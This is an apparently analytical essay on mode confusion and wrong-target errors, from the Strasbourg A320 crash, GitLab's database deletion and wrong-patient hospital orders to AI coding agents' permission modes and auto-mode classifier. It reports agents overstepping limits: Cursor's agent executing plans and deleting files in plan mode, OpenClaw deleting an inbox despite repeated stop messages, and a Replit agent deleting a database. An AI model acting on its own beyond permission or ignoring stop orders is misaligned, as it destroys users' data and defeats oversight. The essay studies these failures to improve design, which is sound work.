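On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, and 87 of the 96 people aboard died. The crew had begun the descent at the right place, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute instead of the procedure's rate of about 800.

The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On this aircraft, pilots used the same knob and display window to set either an angle or a rate of descent, and they pressed a separate button to switch between the two modes. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* explains that the window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". Letters nearby showed the active mode, but they were a third the size of the numerals.

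It is tempting to conclude that the crew set an angle while the autopilot was in the mode for a rate. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) is more cautious. Its investigators found that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, the mode for a rate, but they could not establish with certainty how the wrong command came about. They rated two explanations "quite probable":

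1. The crew believed that they had selected the mode for an angle. They had either forgotten to switch or pressed the wrong button, since an identical one sat right beside the knob.
2. The crew had decided to stay in vertical speed mode, but set 33 because it was the figure from the briefing.

They considered an equipment fault "not very probable". The button might have failed, or the panel might have sent a different value from the one it displayed. By the end of 1992, A320s had flown 1.4 million hours, and operators had found one panel with the second fault.

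Only the first explanation describes a mode error. In the second, the crew knew the mode but set the wrong number, probably because they substituted a familiar figure for the right one. Some later accounts omit this distinction. Rosenkrans cites a website on cockpit automation that quotes the investigators' first hypothesis as though it were their finding, and according to the FAA summary, they called the mix-up "highly probable". Strasbourg is therefore weaker evidence about mode errors than its fame suggests. Still, both explanations involve a display on which 33 and 3.3 looked much alike.

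Whatever the first error was, the crew then failed to notice a dangerous descent for most of a minute. The vertical speed reading should have been amber for the last 40 seconds. The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, so he had evidently noticed the aircraft was going too fast, but he doesn't seem to have asked why. The investigators thought both pilots were absorbed in lining up with the runway and had left the descent entirely to the autopilot.

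Recovery was also less likely because the pilots had only 162 and 61 hours on the A320, they communicated little, and the aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism investigators could not show that the panel's layout alone caused the error, but they judged that its design made confusion considerably more probable, "particularly for a crew new to the aircraft". Later displays show the descent rate in full, as "-3300".

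### Royal Majesty, 1995: a change that nobody commanded

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning. In this mode it calculated the ship's position from an earlier position, the speed and the heading, without allowing for wind or current. The following evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

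The officers missed the change of mode, and the NTSB found that the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect the change or to recognise the data that marked the positions as invalid. The autopilot steered by the estimates as if they were satellite fixes, while wind and sea pushed the ship steadily to the west-southwest. It had an off-track alarm with a limit of 200 metres, but such an alarm is little use if the position it relies on is drifting away from the ship's true position.

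The NTSB describes the receiver's "SOL" indication, which meant that it had no valid satellite position. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* adds that a brief alarm sounded as the ship was clearing the harbour and that a small "DR" appeared on the display. None of these showed that the autopilot had stopped correcting for drift, which the officers most needed to know.

This was an error of omission. Nobody set a wrong value or pressed a wrong key, and the officers had more than a day to catch the problem. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*. Afterwards the crew found their true position with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system. They could presumably have checked their position this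 way at any point in the voyage.

The hidden mode does not fully excuse the officers, but they were not solely to blame. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included inadequate international standards for training crews on such equipment and for designing, installing and testing it.

### Nogales, 2006: a lever with two functions

A mode can also change because control moves from one place to another. Before a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in 2006, control passed between two consoles whose levers had different functions.

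This arrangement is hazardous even if both consoles work perfectly and clearly show what they control. A lever position that is harmless at one console may be a command at the other, and the command takes effect at the handover even though nobody has moved the lever. To prevent this, someone has to check the lever before the handover, when its position still looks right for its current job.

This error is hard to classify as either commission or omission. The operator set the lever, but its position became the wrong input only later.

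### Fewer modes, and modes that people can hear or feel

The most direct remedy is to have fewer modes. Boeing researchers estimated in 2004 that a typical airliner had about 25. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing proposal for a new design with seven, named after what the aircraft does, such as "climb" or "left turn". Designers can't always reduce the number of modes, because customers want different functions and different ways of flying work better in different circumstances.

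If the modes have to stay, designers can make them more obvious. A pilot's eyes are usually busy, so Sarter and Woods suggested using hearing and touch, and cited two lines of research on simpler computer systems. Monk (1986) worked on playing a sound with each key press that depended on the mode. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) worked on modes that stay on only while the user holds down a foot pedal, so the user can always feel that the mode is on.

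A pedal makes it hard to forget a mode, and the mode ends when the user lifts their foot, but it suits only modes that the user chooses. It would not have alerted the officers of the Royal Majesty when their receiver switched to dead reckoning. A sound tied to a key press comes just after the input, which is soon enough if the user is typing a word and can stop after the first letter, but too late if one key press does the damage. It also doesn't help a supervisor who presses no keys, and an indirect mode change would need its own sound. Sarter and Woods thought in 1993 that researchers had "barely begun" to study these questions.

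They were more doubtful about machines that block or question a wrong input. Such a machine has to infer what the user intends, or else query almost every action. They also considered requiring every member of the team, human and machine, to agree to each input. This might help everyone keep track of the mode, but it would restore much of the work that automation was supposed to save.

Regulators have relied a good deal on visual signals. In 2006 the FAA amended its rules on automatic flight guidance for the first time since 1964. In the accompanying guidance, it asked for an attention-getting signal when a new mode engages, such as a box or flashing for about ten seconds. It added that sounds may be warranted too, for example when the autopilot is nearing the limits of what it can control.

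A box may not be enough. The A320 at Strasbourg already drew one around each new mode for ten seconds. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism investigators worked out that a pilot could read the mode only when looking within about 2 degrees of it, and concluded that a pilot who wasn't expecting a change could easily miss it. Boeing later put the share of undetected changes at 30–40%, also for a display with a box.

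Airlines have tried to reduce mode errors through procedure. The US airlines' trade association advised pilots to scan the mode display deliberately throughout the flight, not just after pressing a button, because so many mode changes happen without a button press. This is sensible advice for catching these indirect changes, but it requires pilots to keep checking a display that nearly always shows what they expect, and people are not very good at that.

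## Permission modes of AI agents

Coding agents have permission modes because people want to be asked about different things at different times. A developer may want to approve every change to a payment system but none to a throwaway script. A developer who mistakes which mode the agent is in will misjudge what it can do without asking.

### What each mode lets through

Anthropic documented six permission modes for Claude Code in late 2026.

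| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the working folder and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also create and edit files in that folder, and run seven common file commands there, including the ones that move and delete files |
| Plan | Read files and run commands to explore, but not edit source files until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Read and edit files in the working folder, and take other actions if a second model, the classifier, lets them through |
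| Don't ask | Whatever manual mode runs unasked, plus actions that the user approved in advance; it refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, though a command to delete the home folder, for example, normally still brings up a prompt |

The modes don't quite form a scale from cautious to permissive, though their names suggest one. In accept edits mode, the agent can delete a file in the working folder without review. In auto mode, the same command goes to the classifier, which by default blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session.

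CoCo, the coding agent from the data company Snowflake, has a similar oddity in its three approval modes. In the most cautious and most permissive modes, it always asks before creating an automation, a job that keeps running after the chat ends. In the middle mode, Auto, it can create one without asking if the automation matches what the user wanted.

Manual mode also varies from user to user, because people can write rules that approve certain commands in advance. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Many of the rules covered any Python command, which in practice permits almost anything. Claude Code sets these broad rules aside in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it. For someone with a broad rule, switching from auto to manual can therefore let commands run with no review, even though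 it sounds like the careful choice.

### Two presses of Shift+Tab

In a terminal, each press of Shift+Tab switches Claude Code to the next permission mode. The order is usually auto, manual, accept edits, plan, then auto again. If a session starts in manual, two presses reach plan mode, and a developer who does this every morning will probably stop thinking about it.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode on several of its plans, including Pro, Max and Team. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting or restriction prevents it. The same two presses now switch from auto to manual and then to accept edits. If the developer then asks the agent how it would reorganise a folder, believing that it can only plan, the agent can start moving and deleting files there without asking.

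This example follows from the documented behaviour and is not a known incident. It would be a mode error, because the two presses are correct for a session that began in manual mode. The developer would have been safer in one respect pressing nothing, because the classifier in auto mode would have reviewed the deletions.

The change affects people who had never chosen a starting mode. Those who had set one kept it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Everyone else sees a single notice, at the top of the first terminal session that starts in auto by default. They may keep pressing twice out of habit for months afterward.

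Typing "/plan" before a request is safer than learning to press three times, because it selects plan mode by name, whatever mode the session started in. A session starts in manual if the chosen model doesn't support auto mode, or if an administrator or Anthropic has turned auto mode off. A project's settings file can make sessions start in plan. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, sessions start in manual with auto mode available, so three presses there lead to auto.

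The status bar shows the current mode throughout, with a pause sign for manual and plan and a double arrow for accept edits and auto. A developer who glanced at it after the second press would see "accept edits on" and could correct the error before typing anything. But pilots often missed mode changes that their displays showed correctly, and a developer who has pressed the same keys many times has little reason to look.

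### Comparing the machine with the user's belief

An engineer can look for errors like this one systematically by drawing two state diagrams, one of the machine and one of what the user believes about it. Each diagram has a circle for each mode and an arrow for each input that changes the mode. The engineer then traces the same inputs through both diagrams and records the pair of states after each input.

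Let R(m) be the set of actions that the agent can take in mode m without asking permission. If the agent is in mode a while the user believes it is in mode b, the pair (a, b) is dangerous when R(a) contains an action that R(b) does not. The Shift+Tab example has four dangerous pairs, assuming that the user has written no extra rules.

| Presses | Actual mode | Believed mode | Is the pair dangerous? |
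|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Auto | Manual | Yes: the agent can edit files when the user expects it to ask |
| 1 | Manual | Accept edits | No: the agent asks more often than the user expects |
| 2 | Accept edits | Plan | Yes: the agent can edit and delete files when the user expects only a plan |
| 3 | Plan | Auto | No: the agent only plans when the user expects it to do the work |

The two diagrams have the same arrows but different starting points. Each press moves both by one step, so the mismatch remains unless the user looks at the status bar. In the two harmless pairs, the agent does less than the user expects, which can waste an afternoon but also reveals the error.

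The method also detects the case in which Shift+Tab approves a waiting plan. The machine's diagram needs two circles for plan mode, one for when the agent is still working on the plan and one for when the plan is ready. Shift+Tab leaves plan mode from the first and approves the plan from the second. The agent moves the machine from the first to the second by finishing its plan, so this is an indirect mode change. If the user hasn't noticed the change, their diagram has only one circle for plan mode, and the next press leads to different circles in the two diagrams.

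In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) used a state diagram to test whether a display gives people enough information. Their example was an incident on a rainy night, when Degani was driving on a highway. He set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour, and when the traffic sped up he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles. By then he had forgotten the cruise control. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot to slow down, and just below 40 the cruise control took over with a jolt. He lost control of the car as it entered an intersection, which was empty.

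Andre and Degani diagrammed the cruise control system with five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. At two of these levels, the driver controlled the speed and the controls looked identical, but only one level let the cruise control take over when the car slowed to the set speed. A driver who knew the system perfectly but had forgotten their earlier actions could not have predicted what lifting their foot off the accelerator would do. Andre and Degani think a display should spare drivers from having to remember this.

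Claude Code's status bar passes this test for the four modes in the example, but not always for plan mode. If the user starts a terminal session with bypass permissions available, Claude Code stops enforcing plan mode's block on edits. It still tells the model to plan without editing, but an edit the model attempts goes through without a prompt. The documented label is "plan mode on" in both cases. This combination can't be rare, since Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

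Degani and Michael Heymann developed the comparison of two diagrams further in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). They compared a model of the machine with the model that a user would form from the display and the manual, and looked for places where the two differed. The computer scientist John Rushby automated the search in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002). He used a model checker, a program that explores every combination of states that a system can reach. Rushby gave it a model of an airliner's autopilot and a pilot's simplified mental model of that autopilot, and used it to find sequences of events after which the two differed.

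In *Analyzing Software Specifications for Mode Confusion Potential* (1997), Nancy Leveson and colleagues proposed searching the automation's specification for features that tend to mislead people, such as indirect mode changes, inputs with side effects, and inconsistent behaviour between modes. This approach relied less on a model of the user.

The comparison has a serious limit because someone has to guess the user's model. The Shift+Tab example assumes a developer who counts presses and never looks at the bar. Another developer may read the bar every time but wrongly believe that plan mode runs no commands. Engineers can take the model from manuals, training courses or interviews, but people forget what they read and simplify what they remember. When a model checker finds no disagreement, the result applies only to the beliefs it was given. A disagreement shows that an error is possible,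 but not how often people make it.

Leveson's approach needs fewer guesses, but it also flags features that mislead almost no one. A vendor could check some guesses against its own logs. For example, two quick presses at the start of a session, followed by a request for a plan and then a hasty interruption, would be reasonable evidence that the developer expected a different mode.

### Inputs with a second effect

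Several documented traps come from a single answer that does two things.

Approving a plan in Claude Code also changes the permission mode. One approval option starts the work in auto mode, while another makes the agent ask about each edit. The first option accepts edits automatically if auto mode isn't available, and switches the session to bypass if the user started it with bypass permissions enabled. The option's label states the new mode, but a developer who has just read a long plan is probably thinking about whether the plan is good, and may give little thought to how closely to watch the work. If the session switches to bypass, that choice also applies to whatever the agent does after finishing the plan.

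A prompt to approve a single shell command can also include an option that changes the permission mode. Since version 2.1.247, Claude Code has offered "Yes, and switch to auto mode" on many of these prompts. Someone who means to approve one command could select that option by mistake and stop receiving routine prompts for the rest of the session.

Auto mode also suspends itself if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user, and users can't change these thresholds. This is an indirect mode change in the safe direction, because the agent can then do less than the user expects. It mainly inconveniences people who leave a long job running and come back to find an unanswered prompt. But approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on, so a developer who has just noticed the prompts and prefers them will stop getting them after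 approving one.

Claude Code better handles the case where a user switches modes while the classifier is still evaluating an action. If the new mode would not have used the classifier for that action, Claude Code discards the verdict and usually asks the user instead.

A setting can also apply more widely than its position on the screen suggests. In Snowflake's CoCo, users pick the approval mode from a menu beside a chat's text box, but the choice applies to the whole machine, including every other chat in every project. Suppose a developer has one chat working on a disposable copy of some code and another connected to live company data. If they choose Bypass Approvals in the first, actions in the second also stop requiring approval, and they have done nothing in the second chat that would make them think about its mode.

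CoCo's individual prompts make the menu easier to misread because they offer permission for one call, for the current chat, or permanently. A user who has learned that a permission can apply to one chat might well assume the same of the menu. Snowflake's documentation states the actual scope clearly.

The user imagines a separate state machine for each chat, but the real system has a single mode shared by all chat windows. A test that runs only one chat at a time would never reveal this mismatch.

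### Plan mode in Cursor

The traps above are documented features that work as Anthropic and Snowflake intended. Reports about plan mode in the code editor Cursor are harder to classify, because some describe what seem to have been bugs. Three posts on Cursor's forum illustrate the difference, though each is one user's account, without enough evidence to establish exactly what happened.

*Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing* (2026) describes a user who was discussing a plan with Cursor's agent. The agent suggested a heading for the document, and the user replied "let's use it", meaning the heading. The agent instead carried out the entire plan and changed files. Cursor's staff asked about a setting that lets the agent move from planning to execution without approval. The user posted their settings and later said the problem had happened again. Staff could not reproduce it but eventually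 said an update had dealt with it.

The user was right about which mode the agent was in but wrong about what could end it, so this isn't a mode error in the usual sense. They expected to have to say something like "execute" or press a button, and did not expect a remark about a heading to be enough. A colleague might also misunderstand "let's use it", but would probably check before rewriting the files.

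The method of comparing diagrams, at least in its simple form, also fails in such a case. Shift+Tab always moves Claude Code along the same arrow from a given state, but no one can list in advance which sentences a language model will treat as an order to proceed. An engineer could draw an arrow for "any message", but the comparison would then show a possible disagreement after everything the user typed. Requiring a separate button for execution would remove the problem, and the user suggested this as one remedy.

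The second post, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* (2025), almost certainly describes a software fault. The user said Cursor carried out a half-finished plan while they were away from their desk, creating about 50 files and deleting or changing others. Staff replied that they knew about plans running without confirmation and were working on the problem. They thought the user's absence ruled out an accidental click. The user could have clicked just before leaving, but firmly denied doing so.

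The same post includes a long analysis in which the agent blames the tool that creates plans. This is weak evidence of the cause, for the same reason that the Replit agent's message about the database it deleted is weak evidence. The most useful detail is that the agent said it had received an instruction to implement the plan, while the user said they never typed one. If both are right, the user made no error.

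*PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues*, from around the end of 2025, is a mixed case. The user was in plan mode and wrote "just put the sed commands in the deploy-local script", which sounds like an order to edit a file. The agent edited the script and committed the change to the project's history. But the user said the mode button had switched from "plan" to "agent" on its own, and staff called this a known issue.

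The instruction may have been careless for someone who wanted only a plan, but it should not have mattered, because people choose a mode like this partly to protect themselves from their own loose wording. According to the post, the software was still reminding the model not to make edits while the model made them. If so, plan mode relied at least partly on asking the model not to edit rather than on blocking its editing tools. Claude Code's plan mode works similarly when bypass permissions are available, though Anthropic has documented that exception.

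### Stop messages that did not stop the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, could not stop an agent from deleting the emails in her inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident and describes her screenshot of the chat.

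Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew so long that the software compacted it, condensing older material to make room. According to Yue, the compaction removed the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

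The screenshot shows her trying to intervene from her phone:

- At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on.
- At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that".
- At 6:02 she wrote "Stop don't do anything".
- At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent continued, and she ran to her Mac mini to stop it there.

The evidence for this case is Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) raised the possibility that none of it was real. It also quoted another user, who said that OpenClaw would have aborted if Yue had sent only the word "stop". The screenshots show several variations, but never that word on its own.

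OpenClaw's changes support this explanation. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run in version 2026.2.24, whose number seems to refer to the day after Yue's post. The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* also includes "stop don't do anything". All three orders she sent would now work, provided each was a message on its own. A longer message such as "stop, you're deleting my inbox" is not on the list.

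The chat box served as two controls. A message that exactly matched a phrase on the list was a command that aborted the run. Any other message was conversation for the agent to consider when the message's turn came, which could be very late. A January 2026 copy of the documentation in openskynet, a variant of OpenClaw, describes a default in which messages sent during a run wait until the run ends. If Yue was using this setting, her orders to stop deleting would have reached the agent only after it had finished. Nobody has published which setting she used.

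She made more than one kind of error. She called trusting the agent with her real inbox a "rookie mistake" and said she had grown overconfident, so by her own account that was a misjudgement. Her stop messages were a slip by the working test. She was right to want the agent to halt, and her words would have stopped almost any person, but the software received them as ordinary conversation. A designer could have prevented this slip more easily than she could.

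Losing the first instruction was not Yue's error. "Don't action until I tell you to" was in effect a permission mode, and the compaction ended it without any notice to her. The officers of the Royal Majesty similarly missed the switch to dead reckoning, but Yue had even less information than they did, because a mode that exists only in a conversation has no indicator.

Anthropic documents a related weakness in Claude Code. If a user in auto mode writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to push code to a shared repository. But the classifier re-reads the conversation each time to find such limits, so compaction can remove them. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which the software stores separately from the conversation.

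Wang and colleagues classify the inbox case as an "intervention or handoff failure", in which a person recognises the problem and tries to stop it but does not regain control. They have a separate category for cases in which the person has no real chance to act. Yue had at least three minutes, which would have been ample time to act with a working control.

OpenClaw has since changed how it handles ordinary messages during a run. Its *Command queue* explains that, by default, the agent now receives the message before its next decision, once any tool already running has finished. The agent would therefore see "please leave the inbox alone" sooner than under the old default, but it would still have to interpret the message and choose to comply, and a deletion command already under way would continue.

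Users can instead choose a setting in which any new message aborts the run. Yue's first question, about what was going on, would then probably have stopped the deletion. But the setting would also abort a long, useful job whenever someone sent the agent a helpful remark.

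## The right action on the wrong target

Summer Yue sent her messages to the right agent, but the software did not treat them as commands. A wrong-target error is the opposite problem, in which a command works as designed but goes to the wrong agent, server or valve. The control does what the supervisor expects, unlike the lever at Nogales, whose function depended on the console.

### How a similar object takes the intended one's place

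Most wrong-target errors are what Norman calls description errors, in which a loose description such as "the cup" fits more than one object. In one slip he collected, a person meant to pour orange juice into a glass but poured it into the coffee cup beside it. In another, a person meant to measure out rice but poured cooking oil, because both were in glass containers on the counter.

When two objects fit an intended action, Norman's theory suggests that a person is more likely to act on one that is close by or recently used. But the wrong object need not be nearby. In one slip from the collection, someone threw a dirty T-shirt into the toilet although the laundry basket was in a different room, apparently because the two containers had similar shapes.

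Like mode errors, these slips can go unnoticed for some time. The person who poured juice into the coffee cup drank it, and noticed the slip only when she wanted coffee.

"The database" is a clear description when a developer has one database connection open, but it becomes ambiguous when they open a second to compare records. "The left window" can come to mean a different window after the developer rearranges the screen. Similar names, identical layouts and extra open sessions make such confusion more likely. An interruption can also lead to the wrong target, because the person returns knowing what to do but has to find the object again, and may carry on in whichever window is in front.

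### GitLab, 2017: two servers with nearly the same name

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, ran its website from a primary database server called db1.cluster.gitlab.com. A secondary server, db2.cluster.gitlab.com, held a copy and could take over if the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer erased the wrong one:

1. At about 23:00 UTC, after hours of heavy load, the secondary had fallen too far behind to catch up. Engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything from the primary again.
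2. An engineer emptied the directory on the secondary and started the copying program, which hung without any useful output.
3. The program eventually reported that the primary had too few connections available. The engineers raised the limit and got the database to restart, but the program still hung.
4. At about 23:30, an engineer guessed that the earlier attempts had left files in the secondary's directory and decided to empty it again.
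5. The engineer ran the deletion on the primary, believing it was the secondary.

According to the company's log, which InfoQ (2017) quotes, the engineer noticed the mistake after a second or two. By the time the engineer stopped the command, it had removed about 300 GB.

This was a slip by the working test, because the engineer meant to empty the directory on the other server. But it followed a misjudgement that the copying program had failed. The program normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data, as a colleague who was away at the time later explained. GitLab's instructions did not mention this. Deleting the files on the right server would not have fixed anything, but it would have been harmless, since that directory was empty according to the log.

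The two names differ by one digit, and the team had been dealing with both servers for half an hour. Either fact could explain the slip, but GitLab does not say why the engineer acted on the primary.

The site was down for about 18 hours. The company lost roughly six hours of changes to its database, affecting about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The secondary could not take over because the engineers had already emptied it. The daily backups had been failing because they used the wrong version of the backup program, and the mail system had rejected the warnings. The company recovered the rest of the data from a copy that an engineer had made six hours earlier for an unrelated test.

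Afterwards GitLab planned to change the command prompt on every server to show more clearly which server an engineer was using. It also began taking hourly copies of the data. It decided against blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that a safer delete command would protect only against that one accident. I think GitLab was right to prioritize the copies, because they help even when an engineer doesn't look at the prompt.

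### Turkey Point, 1983: duplicate safety equipment

Nuclear plants have many objects that look alike. Many sites have two or more similar reactors, and engineers duplicate safety systems in separate "trains" so that one can work if another fails. GitLab had a secondary server for the same reason. Spare equipment protects against breakdowns, but people can mistake it for the intended target.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an error discovered on 19 April 1983 at the Turkey Point plant in Florida. An operator was supposed to close valves on certain steam lines in the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water if the normal supply fails, but instead closed the valves on the lines to pumps B and C, the pumps that were available for use. This presumably left the available pumps without steam and the lines that the operator meant to close still open. A supervisor who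 stops the wrong agent similarly halts a useful job and leaves the troublesome one running.

The NRC then looked for similar cases and found 26 more between January 1981 and about August 1983, according to *Human error in events involving wrong unit or wrong train* (1984). In each, someone had disabled a safety function by working on the wrong reactor or train. Of the 27 cases in all, 19 arose from errors during maintenance and testing. In a notice to plants, the NRC referred to at least 50 other reports of work on the wrong unit, train or system. We can't turn these counts into a rate without knowing how many times workers chose the right equipment.

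According to the same notice, in many cases nobody recognised the loss for a long time. Standby equipment does nothing visible until someone needs it, so its loss can easily go unnoticed. With other targets, the error is obvious immediately. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in December 2012 an operator at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama opened the wrong circuit breaker while a reactor was at full power, and the reactor shut down. NRC inspectors attributed the error to inadequate self-checking, peer checks and pre-job briefing.

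### Orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals have much better figures, because their computers log every order for a drug, test or scan. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) identified likely errors by searching these logs for cases where a clinician placed an order for one patient, withdrew it within 10 minutes, and placed it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

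To check the method, the researchers telephoned clinicians soon after such events and confirmed that 170 of 223 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. They then applied the method to four hospitals' records for 2009 and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient that year. That is 58 per 100,000 orders, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, and one in six clinicians had made the error at least once. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine cases per hospital per year.

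The method finds only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected within minutes. It misses the ones that reach a patient, which can be fatal. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a man in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because someone had accidentally opened another patient's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order.

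Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that, in the telephone interviews, clinicians attributed 80.6% of the errors to interruption and only 10.6% to clicking an adjacent name. Earlier researchers, relying on surveys and focus groups, had thought that this kind of misclick caused most of the errors.

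The 80.6% figure is less conclusive than it looks because it leaves out how often interruptions occur during correct orders. If most orders involve an interruption, most errors will too, even if interruptions are harmless. Interruptions likely do cause some errors, as Norman's theory and the clinicians' own accounts suggest, but probably not 80% of them.

*Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviewed 15 studies, all from the United States. The risk of entering an order for the wrong patient was higher when patients had similar surnames or ages, or lay in nearby beds. The title of one study, "I meant that med for Baylee not Bailey!", sounds like a clear answer to the working test. Typical rates were about 32 to 61 per 100,000 orders, but 142 to 202 in emergency departments.

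### Asking the clinician to identify the patient

In the second part of their study, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. One group worked as usual. The second saw a message with the patient's name, sex and age, and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before reaching the order screen.

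The click reduced the odds of a withdrawn and re-entered order by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Typing the details reduced them by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71), probably because people can learn to click without reading, while typing makes them think of a particular patient. A clinician who copies the details from the screen gets less protection but still has to read them.

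Even the stronger check left about 60% of the errors, and such checks take time. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied five emergency departments that made clinicians wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Errors fell by 30% at first and were still 24.8% lower two years later. The study was not randomized, though the initial reduction remained when the researchers compared emergency patients with inpatients. Each confirmation message took an average of 4.2 seconds, and preventing one error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, which I calculate to be nearly 1,300 messages.

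Making patients easier to tell apart takes less of the clinician's time. Hospitals often gave newborns temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". One intensive care unit added the mother's first name, giving "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson". Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient order then fell by 36%. The study compared orders before and after the change, so something else may have contributed.

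*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of about 2.6 million orders, found fewer errors for patients whose photographs appeared on the screen. It was also observational, and patients with photographs may have differed from those without. Still, both results are what we would expect if these errors come from descriptions that fit two people.

### One open record or four

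In 2016, US safety guidance recommended, on the basis of expert opinion, that clinicians be able to open only one patient's record at a time, to reduce wrong-patient errors. Hospitals disagreed about it. Among those whose software could display several records, 41% allowed only one and 42% allowed three or more, according to *Clinician Experience of Electronic Health Record Configurations Displaying 1 vs 4 Records* (2019).

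Adelman's group tested the recommendation in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019). Between October 2015 and April 2017, they randomly assigned 1,669 clinicians at a New York health system to a limit of one open record at a time and another 1,687 to a limit of four. The clinicians placed 12.1 million orders in about 4.5 million sessions, where a session is a series of orders for one patient. The researchers counted errors by the same method as before.

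| Setting | Errors per 100,000 sessions, one record allowed | Errors per 100,000 sessions, up to four allowed | Sessions with only one record open, where four were allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 157.8 | 161.3 | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 83.4% |
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 66.2% |

The limit made no significant difference overall (odds ratio 1.03, 0.90 to 1.20) or in any setting. But clinicians who could open four records usually had only one open, so in most sessions the two groups worked the same way. The trial therefore tested the limit well but was a weaker test of whether having several records open causes errors.

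The emergency departments are the most informative setting, because clinicians there had several records open in about two-thirds of sessions when the software allowed it. The odds ratio was 1.00, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.20. If having several records open adds a fixed risk to a session, and all other sessions carry the same risk in both groups, this interval allows sessions with several records open to be up to about 30% riskier. A doubling of the risk is hard to reconcile with the interval.

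The trial also shows how people could have come to believe in the rule. Among clinicians who could open four records, errors did rise with the number open. Jason Adelman explains in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?* that this association largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the setting. Clinicians in busy hospital wards and emergency departments opened more records and also made more errors. Adelman suspects that open records are mainly a sign of a busy workplace, where people look after several patients and are often interrupted. Someone who investigated only the errors would often have found several records open and might easily have blamed them.

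The limit may also have failed to help because it removed one opportunity for error but added another. A clinician who can have only one record open must close it and find the next patient in a list, and may choose the wrong name there. The trial didn't separate these two effects.

Two other studies also found no significant benefit from limiting the number of open records. Udeh, Canfield and Briskin (2021), in *Association between limiting the number of open records*, studied clinicians who treat critically ill patients remotely. *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order* studied emergency departments that reduced the maximum from four open charts to two. In those departments, each additional patient per clinician raised the odds of an error by about 2%.

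### Several agents at once

A developer who runs four coding agents in parallel faces many of the conditions that produce wrong-patient orders. The sessions look the same and may have similar names or work on copies of the same project. Each one can interrupt with a prompt while the developer is writing to another.

We have no measurement of how often people send an instruction to the wrong agent. We can't use the hospital rates instead, because they ranged from about 8 to 186 errors per 100,000 sessions across settings in a single trial, and those settings are more like each other than like a software developer's desk.

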